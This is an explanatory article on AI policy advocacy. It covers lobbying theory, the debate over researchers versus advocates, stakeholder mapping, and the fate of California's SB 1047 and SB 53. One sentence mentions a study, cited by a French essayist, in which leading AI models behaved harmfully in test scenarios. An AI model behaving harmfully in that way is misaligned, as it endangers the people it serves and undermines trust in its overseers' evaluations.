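# AI policy advocacy: finding decision makers, building coalitions and learning how decisions are made

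## What advocacy is, and how it differs from making an argument

AI policy advocacy is organised work to get governments to adopt, change or reject particular rules on artificial intelligence. Companies and trade associations do much of it, as do unions, charities and professional bodies. Since about 2023, a few small groups have worked on it full time because their members think frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose systems) could cause a catastrophe. These groups typically ask for safety tests before release, outside audits, or legal protection for employees who report dangers.

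Many AI policy advocates came to politics from research, where a good argument counts for more than it does in government. Suppose a team publishes a paper showing, beyond reasonable dispute, that independent audits of AI models catch dangerous faults that the developers' own tests miss. A legislator's aide has no time to read it. An official at the relevant agency reads it and agrees, but no law gives her the power to order an audit and nothing in her job requires her to ask for one. The minister who could seek such a law would make enemies of several large companies and gain nothing that voters would notice. No audit takes place, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

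*An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a sequence of essays by Jason Green-Lowe, estimates how little time a congressional staffer has for each policy proposal. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. Congressional staffers research, draft and advise for a legislator or committee. He assumes that a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers perhaps six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each area. If each area has 20 topics and each topic has 25 live proposals, the staffer has one hour a year for each proposal, and interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes. These inputs are guesses, but even if the true figure were five times higher, the staffer would have only an afternoon.

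### One proposal, four kinds of work

Advocacy is all organised work to get a particular public decision made. It includes alliances, public campaigns and lobbying, which is direct contact with officials or legislators about a specific decision. Public persuasion changes what large numbers of people believe or care about. Research here means work to find out what is true or what a policy would do.

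The legal meaning of lobbying is narrower and differs by country, so the same conversation can count as lobbying in one capital but not in another. US federal law requires people to register once their paid contacts and working time pass certain thresholds. The British statutory register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, while the EU's register also covers indirect attempts at influence.

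The audit proposal takes a different form in each of these kinds of work. The researchers find that outside auditors catch more faults. Somebody then has to turn that finding into text that sets out which models the duty covers, who may act as an auditor, who sees the results, and what happens to a developer that fails. A lobbyist takes a two-page version to a committee staffer with a request (practitioners say "the ask"), for instance that the senator add one section to a bill before the committee votes on it. Meanwhile, a public campaign prompts people in the senator's state to call about the proposal, which gives her a reason to act. If things go well, she becomes a champion, a legislator who uses her own time and standing to advance the proposal.

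Researchers succeed if they are right, while lobbyists succeed if a decision maker does what they ask. A decision maker is someone who can adopt, change, delay or block a policy, and may agree with everything a lobbyist says and still not act. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and whether any of them promised to do anything differently. Much of the skill of lobbying is tacit knowledge, which people who have it cannot fully put into written rules.

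### The routes to a law or rule

Every route has stages at which one person or body can stop a proposal. Political scientists call such a stage a veto point.

In the United States, a member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber's presiding officer refers it to a committee. The committee's chair largely decides whether to take it up, and most bills get no further. If the chair takes it up, the committee may hold hearings, then amends the text in a session called a markup and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The House decides by simple majority, and its leaders control when the vote happens. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can usually hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. The second chamber must then pass the same text, or the two must settle their differences and vote again. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and a veto stands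 unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Because so few bills become law on their own, advocates often try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation.

In the United Kingdom, the government drafts most of the bills that become law and normally passes them with its majority in the House of Commons. Outsiders can realistically change only the wording. After members debate the bill's principle at second reading, a committee goes through it clause by clause. Any MP or peer may propose amendments then and at the report stage that follows. Few amendments pass the Commons against the government's wishes. They have better prospects in the House of Lords, where no party has a majority, and a well-supported amendment sometimes leads a minister to propose her own version. The two houses then send the bill back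 and forth until they agree, though the Commons can override the Lords on most bills after about a year's delay.

The European Union divides lawmaking among three institutions. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each adopt a position on the proposal. Negotiators from all three then work out one text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and Council must both approve it. Approval in the Council usually requires the votes of at least 15 states that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

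Statutes leave many details open, and agencies fill them in with binding rules, a process called rulemaking. A US agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues a final version with its reasons. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency lacked the authority or reasoned badly. British ministers make comparable rules through secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but almost never amends, and the European Commission has similar delegated powers. If a law required only that developers commission "an independent audit", the meaning of "independent" would depend on this later stage, which gets much less attention.

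### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists long had two kinds of theory about what lobbyists do along these routes. In exchange theories, interest groups trade campaign money for votes. In persuasion theories, lobbyists change legislators' minds by giving them information they lack. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argued that neither theory fits how lobbyists spend their time. A classic 1963 study of American trade policy had reported that lobbyists mostly visited legislators who already agreed with them, and later surveys found the same. Lobbyists would have little reason to buy the votes of these legislators, and even less reason to try to persuade them.

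Exchange theories have other problems. Neither party can enforce the bargain, and the sums are implausibly small. Hall and Deardorff cite one careful estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by about $180. Groups with no campaign money still get meetings, and legislators' offices often call them first. Persuasion theories imply that lobbyists should give undecided legislators the most attention, but they give them rather little.

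Hall and Deardorff proposed instead that lobbying is mainly "a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence, and legislative labor" to legislators who share the group's aim. Their model comes from consumer theory. A legislator wants progress on issue A and on all other issues, O, and her office has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them. She chooses the mix of progress she likes best from the combinations that effort can achieve. Lobbying shifts the limit on those combinations, which economists call her budget line, without changing her preferences.

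Matching an office's own work on AI can add more than giving it help without conditions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an office has 1,000 staff hours and always gives a tenth of its resources to AI, or 100 hours. An advocate gives it finished analysis worth another 100 hours, without conditions. The office now has the equivalent of 1,100 hours and gives 110 to AI, so its staff have moved 90 of their own hours to other issues, such as health care or roads. If the help instead comes only alongside the office's own work, hour for hour, as when a lobbyist and an aide draft an amendment together, the office still spends 100 of its own hours on AI, and these now yield 200 hours' worth of progress. The choice of legislator also matters, because unconditional help adds more in an office that already gives AI a larger share of its time. If this office had been giving AI six tenths of its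 time, the same gift would have added 60 hours instead of 10.

Hall and Deardorff predict from this that lobbyists will work most with their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, who can achieve more with each hour of work. They will leave opponents alone and seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. Lobbying will lead allies to put in more effort, by proposing more amendments, calling more colleagues and pressing harder for a hearing. Researchers who compare lobbying contacts with recorded votes will therefore underestimate the influence of lobbying.

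The theory allows for persuasion only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. Public campaigns also fit the theory, because they influence preferences. If parents of asthmatic children start to care about air pollution, a friendly legislator works harder on it, a hostile one becomes less active, and one near the middle may switch sides. Hall and Miler apply the subsidy idea to agencies. A legislator who intervenes in an agency's decision can draw attention to matters that officials would rather avoid, but such interventions take her office a lot of work, and they argue that lobbyists do part of it.

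Hall and Deardorff's theory does a good job of explaining patterns that scholars already knew, which is easier than predicting new ones, and it describes the US Congress, where members have large staffs and wide freedom to pursue their own projects. It also assumes that allies exist, which is a problem for advocates worried about frontier AI. By a count that circulated in mid-2026, about 40 sitting members of Congress (some 7%) had ever publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI systems. Most of the rest belong to the uncommitted group that Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to pass over. An advocate who follows their theory would find the few committed offices and do as much of their drafting as the rules permit. The theory doesn't explain who would win over the next forty members. Uncommitted members have often never heard the case, so informing them may take less effort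 than the theory, which treats preferences as settled, would suggest. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn from Green-Lowe that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that if lobbying is a subsidy, it also favours whoever can pay for it, even when no legislator does anything improper. The imbalance is visible in Brussels, where Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

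### Whether research or political will is the bottleneck

People who want stronger AI rules disagree about what their movement lacks. Green-Lowe says it needs more advocates, and he starts with companies' incentives. A developer that releases a risky model early keeps the profit and prestige, while everybody bears the harm of any disaster. Developers will adopt a cheap technical safety method without much urging because it improves their product, but they will fight a rule that restrains them, however well researched it is. He writes the value of the movement's policy work as roughly Q × P, the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy, so if P is at or near zero, even excellent ideas change nothing.

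His best-known evidence is a head count. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that the United States has three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title, counting "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff between the two. He left out civil servants, most professors, people in technical safety research, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to 1, and was confident that the true ratio lay between 3 and 4.

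That confidence looks a little high. Green-Lowe did not publish the list, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. He also judged quickly who counted as working on AI governance, and he was raising money for an advocacy group at the time. The exclusions he disclosed have opposite effects on the ratio. Counting his own ten staff as advocates lowers it to 3.1, while counting the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting and data institute, as researchers raises it to 4.0. Sorting people by job title is a bigger problem, because a policy analyst may spend half her week in congressional offices. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that researchers give a tenth of their time to advocacy at half the effectiveness of a professional advocate, which still leaves the equivalent of about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. If they gave three tenths at full effectiveness, the ratio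 would drop to about 1.2. It seems safe to say that researchers outnumbered advocates in this small field in 2025, probably by a good margin, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

The ratio of researchers to advocates can't show by itself which job needs the next person. Green-Lowe argues for more advocates by analogy, saying that a crew of two carpenters has no use for a full-time surveyor. To make the claim exact, suppose there are N advocates and R researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a small fraction r. The total effect is then N(1 + rR). Adding a researcher increases it by rN, while adding an advocate increases it by 1 + rR, which is always larger if researchers outnumber advocates, whatever the value of r. This result assumes that research matters only through the advocates who use it and that the policies they promote do good. Green-Lowe's critics mostly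 dispute one or the other of these assumptions.

In a 2026 essay, the head of a French think tank makes the same case from European and international experience and calls political will the current bottleneck. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums fall below the lowest level on his scale of awareness, and he points out that companies still neglect cheap safety measures that everyone in the field knows. He discloses that his organisation does the kind of work he wants funders to pay for. He also reuses Green-Lowe's count, so the essay does not confirm it independently. One of his own figures shows how much such measurements depend on definitions. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact phrases and found mentions of existential risk in under 1% of them. A reader then used a language model to check each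 submission for concern about loss of control and found it in 7%. He kept his figure for explicit mentions of extinction or human disempowerment but conceded that his search for the word "takeover" had been too narrow.

Some critics of both writers argue, in effect, that the policies are not ready. Today's recommended practices may not be enough for more capable systems, and a hasty law could lock in the wrong approach for years. Green-Lowe answers in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth essay of his sequence, that his core demand is modest. He wants developers to have to check with somebody else, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with whistleblower protection, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He estimates that his group's stricter model bill would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He weighs this against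 a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million a life. The multiplication is right, but a sceptic would doubt the 0.1%. His case is much stronger for whistleblower protection, which would be useful under almost any theory of AI risk, than for a licensing system built around thresholds of computing power, which he admits could become obsolete.

Another worry is that early advocacy can harden opposition. A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already happened. In the reader's account, advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into an executive order on AI, and Republicans turned against a subject on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe partly agrees. He thinks it was a mistake to push for an order that only one party supported, especially one that would have made companies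 report worrying test results without stopping them from releasing the model. He advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties. But he doubts that the hostility runs deep, because the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were mostly waiting for the Trump administration to take a position. Events since then give his view some support. By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had spoken publicly about these risks. However, public remarks commit members to little, and nobody can say how many Republicans would have spoken up without the order.

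The last reply is that advocates rely on researchers for their material. The French essayist shows officials the same experimental paper in every presentation, a study in which leading AI models behaved harmfully in test scenarios, because he has found nothing that works better. A professional advocate who commented on his essay added that campaigns also need research on audiences, since the wrong message can turn listeners away. Green-Lowe doesn't really dispute this. He ranks work by its distance from a government decision. Lobbying is one step away, drafting bills and commissioning polls are two, commenting on other people's proposals is three, and general theory is four. He would keep 10 or 20% of the field on drafting. He objects to papers that recommend nothing a particular official could do. He suggests that a researcher who has just spent four weeks on a paper spend another eight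 hours getting it to someone with the authority to act on it.

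## Finding out who decides

Often, neither the politician who talks most about a subject nor the aide who answers email fastest has authority over the decision. Advocates keep track of who does with a stakeholder map, a working record of who affects the decision, what each person wants, how much power each has and who influences them. A spreadsheet is enough, and most of the work is finding the names.

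Suppose that an advocate wants Congress to adopt the audit proposal. She could build her map in eight steps.

1. State the decision in one sentence that names an institution, an action and a date. Nobody in particular can "take AI risk seriously", but a Senate committee can add an audit section to a certain bill before its March markup.
2. List the formal steps between the proposal's present position and the final signature, including the second chamber and any committee that has to approve spending.
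3. Write a person's name beside each step. For a committee, enter the chair, together with the aide who handles the subject for her.
4. Mark the veto points. Note where inaction is enough to kill the proposal, because a chair who never schedules a bill leaves no vote on the record.
5. Add the people who advise or constrain each person on the list. They include staff, party leaders, donors, unions, large local employers, trusted experts and other politicians whose goodwill that person needs.
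6. Score everyone's power over this decision, position on it and interest in it. Position and interest need separate scores. A chair who mildly opposes a bill but hardly cares may let it through, while a supporter who never thinks about it won't give it an afternoon.
7. Choose whom to approach first.
8. Revise the map after every contact, and ask each person who else will have a say.

A little arithmetic helps with the seventh step. Suppose a bill must pass four votes and then be signed by the governor. An advocate estimates its chances at 90%, 90%, 80% and 90% in the votes, and 40% with the governor. If these chances are independent, the bill has about a 23% chance of becoming law. Adding ten percentage points at the 80% vote would raise that to 26%, while adding ten with the governor would raise it to 29%. In general, adding d to a stage's probability p multiplies the total by 1 + d/p,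 so the same gain helps most at the stage the bill is least likely to pass.

The inputs are guesses, and gaining ten points with a governor may take far more effort than gaining ten with a committee. The steps also affect each other, since an amendment that satisfies one gatekeeper can lose the next one's support. Still, the calculation can help advocates avoid simply starting with whoever replies first. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists work mostly with their allies. By this calculation, the most useful allies will usually be the ones the reluctant gatekeeper listens to.

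### Why a friendly legislator often can't deliver

A member of Congress can introduce an audit bill and have no say in what happens to it next. The first obstacle is referral to a committee, which depends heavily on how the bill is worded. In the Senate, an audit requirement written as consumer protection would probably go to the Commerce Committee, one written as a rule about lawsuits to Judiciary, and one written as a condition of selling to the government to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. A House bill can go to several committees at once, in which case it has to get past several chairs.

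The committee with authority over an AI issue may have no obvious connection with AI. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth describes advising the Democrats on the Banking Committee, where AI came up as a matter of lending law and bank supervision. She notes that two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, lack the power to examine the technology companies that supply the firms they oversee. An advocate who wanted Congress to close that gap would need to work with the Banking Committee, and an ally on the Commerce Committee would be of little help.

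The next obstacle is the committee chair, who controls the agenda. House members can force a bill past an unwilling chair if 218 of them sign a petition, but most such attempts fail. Party leaders can stall a bill after it leaves committee, and they have a large say in what goes into a must-pass bill during the final negotiations. A sponsor who is new, in the minority, or on bad terms with any of these people may be able to do little more than ask them to move the bill.

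Congressional committee staff work for the chair or for the senior member of the minority party, specialise in the committee's subjects and write much of its legislation. Personal staff work for one member and cover whatever that member cares about. Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) profiles both kinds. Alan McQuinn had handled technology for the Democrats on the House Science Committee since 2019 and helped draft and negotiate the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Stuart Styron advised Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can educate colleagues but can't amend or block a bill, though this one's name might well lead a newcomer to approach it first.

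In a member's personal office, the chief of staff is normally the most influential, followed by the legislative director, who supervises policy work. Legislative assistants rank below them and each cover several subjects. Legislative correspondents, who mostly answer constituents' letters, come next, and interns and fellows are last. But members run their offices as they like, and a member who regards an intern as the office's AI expert may follow that intern's advice.

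### A map without committees

That ranking comes from Akash Wasil, who was working on AI governance for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, when he went to Washington in May and June 2023. He sent a short mass email to technology staffers and ended up with 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue in which hath interviews Wasil under the name Orpheus, describes those meetings. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or correspondents. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill, and he thought finding such people was most of the trip's value.

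In a comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a reader who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018, without much success, objected that Wasil had left out the committees. The reader thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four fifths of the power, and that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet because their offices want to look influential and will see anybody. An outsider can begin to find the people who negotiate the text by looking at the committees. Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal, especially to somebody trying to pass a particular bill.

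The reader gave no source for the fractions and admitted not knowing how Congress makes AI policy, so the fractions are best ignored, but the point about committees is right without them. Wasil sorts staffers by rank and sympathy but doesn't say which of them worked for a chair who would handle an AI bill. This probably did him little harm in 2023, since he had gone to learn and raise awareness and had no bill to pass. An advocate with a bill would have needed that information before sending the first email.

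Volunteers tend to start with the legislators who represent them. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for people with no experience of lobbying, sends each reader to their own representative and two senators. It tells them to look up each member's statements on AI, committee seats and past bills. The guide lists three relevant committees in each chamber but omits both Judiciary committees and House Energy and Commerce, which handles a lot of technology law. Few volunteers will live in the district of the relevant committee's chair, so an organiser can identify the chair first and then look for supporters among the chair's constituents.

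### California's SB 1047

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

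SB 1047 moved easily at first. Thomas Umberg's Senate Judiciary Committee heard it in April 2024. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. The Appropriations committees were a less visible danger, because each sends expensive bills to a "suspense file" and can hold them there without much public debate. CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) called this process somewhat opaque. On 15 August 2024 Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's committee, opened a hearing on 315 such bills, and SB 1047 survived it.

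Gatekeepers changed the text of SB 1047, sometimes strengthening it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which held the bill's first Assembly hearing in June. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists amendments that made audits compulsory from 2028 and removed an exemption for models whose developers vouched for their safety. Wiener's amendments of 15 August mostly weakened the bill. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives one sponsor's view of the reasons. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator because stakeholders feared bureaucracy. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI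 disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic, an AI developer, and of many others in the industry.

On the same day, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Members of Congress seldom intervene in state bills, and GovTech's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill* called the move unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued her own statement against the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the open-source developer Mozilla and several trade associations also opposed it.

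#### The power-interest grid

A power-interest grid sorts people by how much they can affect the decision and how much they care about it. The usual advice is to work closely with people who have both power and interest, give powerful people who care less no reason to object, keep interested people with little power informed, and spend little time on everyone else. The grid below shows a supporter's view of SB 1047 in mid-August 2024. The placings are judgements based on the public record, and the signs show support (+), opposition (−) or no declared position (?).

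| | Little sign of interest in this bill | Clear interest in this bill |
|---|---|---|
| **More formal power** | Newsom, who could veto it (?); Wicks, with 315 bills to settle (?); Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas (?) | Wiener, the author (+) |
| **Less formal power** | Legislators outside the relevant committees (?) | The three sponsors (+); Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade groups (−); the eight House Democrats and Pelosi (−) |

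Positions on the grid go out of date quickly. In June Bauer-Kahan would have been at the top right, but by August her committee had finished with the bill. A more serious fault is that the grid treats each person's power as separate from everyone else's. The House Democrats rank low on power because they had no vote in Sacramento, but they belonged to the governor's party and could write to him directly.

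#### The influence map

An influence map records who listens to whom. People usually draw it as names joined by arrows, but a table can hold the same information. A useful map also shows how strong the evidence is for each connection.

| From | To | What is on record | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer-Kahan's committee | Wiener | Amendments in June and his promise of more | Yes, the text changed |
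| Anthropic | Wiener | His statement about its core concerns | Yes, by his account |
| Eight House Democrats | Newsom | Letter of 15 August asking for a veto | Unknown |
| Trade associations | Newsom | Joint letter of 28 August asking for a veto | Unknown |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Pelosi | Pelosi cited Li's article against the bill | Probably some effect |
| Pelosi | Newsom | Her public statement | Unknown |

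The well-documented arrows on this map point to Wiener, but the ones that mattered most by late August point to Newsom. Opponents were also using each other's standing. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which announced that eight business and policy groups had asked for a veto, cited the opposition of Pelosi and the House members. A supporter with this map would have looked for people Newsom trusted who could answer the opponents, and would have found out Newsom's own objections before the August amendments settled the text.

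#### What is known about the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He added that it took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings, and that regulation should rest on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The August amendments had dealt with penalties, bureaucracy and open-source developers, but not his objection about model size.

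These are his documented reasons, but we can only infer who persuaded him. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups later wrote that they had taken the same position on small developers during the fight over SB 1047, so the governor's main complaint was one that business lobbyists had been making. Lofgren had asked for rules based on empirical data, and Newsom used similar language. But when she welcomed his veto, she also said the issue belonged to the federal government, a view he had largely rejected (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). One commentator thought Pelosi had probably been decisive, but the evidence for this is little more than timing. The industry campaign surely made a veto easier, though Newsom might have reached the same view without it.

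### SB 53 and a changed map

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Li, whose article Pelosi had cited, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone planning a second bill now had these three to consider as well as the governor. Some supporters also approached their former opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and the House members who had asked for the veto. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group urged them to pursue nationally the parts of SB 1047 they had praised.

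Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill covering whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. In June the experts published their final report, which strongly emphasized transparency, and in July Wiener rewrote the bill around it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had "perhaps" given him a green light. The unanimous Senate vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the final text, because most of the duties it places on developers were added later.

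Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor. Bauer-Kahan was again a gatekeeper. Anthropic, whose concerns had shaped the August amendments to SB 1047, now supported the bill outright. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists only business associations as opponents, and no frontier developer under its own name. Four of the associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked for changes rather than the bill's defeat.

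One analysis of SB 53 attributes a long list of cuts to the need "to address opposition concerns". Wiener removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million a year to $500 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining provisions mostly required disclosure. Large developers had to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and allowed fines of up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first offence.

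Late in the session the bill also went through an extra step that a list of the usual ones would not include. The September amendments were so large that the Assembly sent the bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee for a hearing on 11 September. She allowed each side two witnesses, for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The new text was printed late the week before, and the committee's analyst warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. An advocate who waited for that hearing to object was probably too late. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

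Newsom signed SB 53, a law aimed at the largest developers, a year after he had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, so his objection to size thresholds was not absolute. The most likely explanation is that lighter duties made a crude threshold tolerable. The expert report may also have influenced him, since Wiener based the bill on it and Anthropic's letter of support cited it. But Wiener later removed the audits, although the experts had emphasised independent evaluation. The bill also kept a threshold based on developer size, which the experts had warned against, and legislators raised that threshold before passage. The report, Anthropic's support and the narrower text all arrived within a few months, so nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much each contributed.

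### Signs that a map is wrong

A long run of pleasant meetings that lead to nothing is a bad sign. Wasil noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they wasted everyone's time. He gave more weight to the minority who sent him drafts, introduced colleagues or came back with questions. If ten friendly meetings have produced no draft, introduction or date, the people contacted probably can't act or don't intend to.

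Advocates may also face a late objection from an office that nobody had mapped. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the House Democrats for Encode Justice and called their intervention "frankly surprising". This may have been partly rhetoric, since Lofgren had written to Wiener on 7 August, a week before the joint letter. But if the sponsors were surprised, they could have found at least two of the eight offices earlier, since Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and Eshoo co-chaired the AI caucus. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Speaker Rivas re SB 1047 letter*, House members told the Assembly's Speaker that they had helped to write the National AI Initiative Act. It helps to ask early who will feel that the subject is already theirs.

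An advocate's map of decision makers also goes out of date after elections. When control of a chamber changes hands, every committee gets a new chair, and many of the aides an advocate has got to know over two years lose their jobs or influence. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by January 2025, less than five months after they signed the letter. On 3 November 2026 Americans will elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate, and Californians will choose a successor to Newsom, whom term limits bar from running again. For the next few weeks, a careful advocate will list two names for many of the posts on her map.

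## Choosing a request and putting it in usable form

After finding out who makes a decision, an advocate still has to choose what to ask each person to do. ControlAI is a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI that would far surpass humans). Halfway through one of its briefings, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what a single member could do about the problem, since knowing about it wouldn't fix it. The briefer has brought up next steps earlier in meetings ever since.

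When Wasil described a licensing regime for frontier AI in Washington in 2023, many congressional staffers asked to see it as draft legislation, which he didn't have. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he says he would bring a draft if he went again, because people seem to take visitors more seriously when they have one.

### Requests and what they cost

A usable request names a date and an action that the official has the authority to take, so that the advocate can check later whether it happened. The table ranks six common requests from the easiest for the official to grant to the hardest. The order is a rough judgement, and party politics can change it.

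| Request | Who can do it | Cost to the official | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement | Any legislator | A few minutes and some risk of embarrassment | Public evidence of support, with no legal force |
| Ask a minister a written question | British MPs and peers; members of Congress can write to an agency instead | A little staff time | Usually an answer on the record, which others can quote |
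| Co-sponsor a bill | Members of the chamber that has the bill | Some standing with colleagues and interest groups | A sign of support that may draw in other members |
| Hold a hearing | Usually a committee chair | Weeks of staff time and a place on a crowded calendar | Public testimony, and sometimes the groundwork for a bill |
| Table an amendment (in the British sense, propose one) | Any MP or peer; in Congress, mainly committee members at markup | Low if the aim is to start a debate, high if the member forces a vote against party leaders | A change in the law if it passes |
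| Fund an office | Ministers, governors and the legislators who write budgets | Money that somebody else wanted | Staff who work on the subject until the money stops |

More effective requests tend to ask more of the official, so an advocate has to weigh how likely a request is to be granted against how much it would achieve. Suppose she thinks a committee chair is 60% likely to sign a statement and 10% likely to hold a hearing. If a signature raises a bill's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points and a hearing raises it by 2, asking for the signature is worth 0.06 points and asking for the hearing is worth 0.2. Asking for a hearing is worth nothing if the member chairs nothing, because that member can't call one.

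A small request can also prepare officials for a larger one. ControlAI began by asking British parliamentarians to support a statement about extinction risk, then made the case for banning superintelligence once they knew the subject. But signing a statement may give an official an easy way to drop the matter, so it helps to have the next request ready.

### "Make AI safer" as three requests

Suppose the advocate wants to make AI safer through independent audits. She has meetings with a backbench MP (one with no government post), the chair of a US Senate committee and a US state governor.

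The MP can table a written question, though he can't order an audit and has nothing to amend if the government has no AI bill before Parliament. The advocate asks him to table the question before the end of the month and gives him the wording: "How many frontier models did the government's AI Security Institute test before release last year, and could their developers have refused?" If the minister answers that developers could have refused, the MP has a reason to seek compulsory testing when the government introduces a bill.

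The advocate asks the committee chair for a hearing on whether developers' own tests catch dangerous faults, to be held by the end of February, before a markup in March. She brings the names of an auditor, a former employee of a developer and a critic of compulsory audits, with questions for each. She also has a draft of the audit section in case the chair's aide asks for it.

A governor can often set conditions on what state agencies buy without waiting for a new law, though the limits differ by state. An advocate might ask for an order requiring that any frontier AI system the state buys has passed an outside audit. The governor's lawyers will want to know what authority supports the order, and the budget office will ask what it costs. Suppose the state signs 40 such contracts a year, an audit costs $50,000, and two officials paid $150,000 each check the reports. If every contract needs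 its own audit, the total is $2.3 million, most of which suppliers will try to pass on in their prices. If the 40 contracts involve only five models and each model needs one audit, the total falls to $550,000. Making this estimate early would lead the advocate to draft the order to require an audit for each model rather than for each contract.

### The papers to bring

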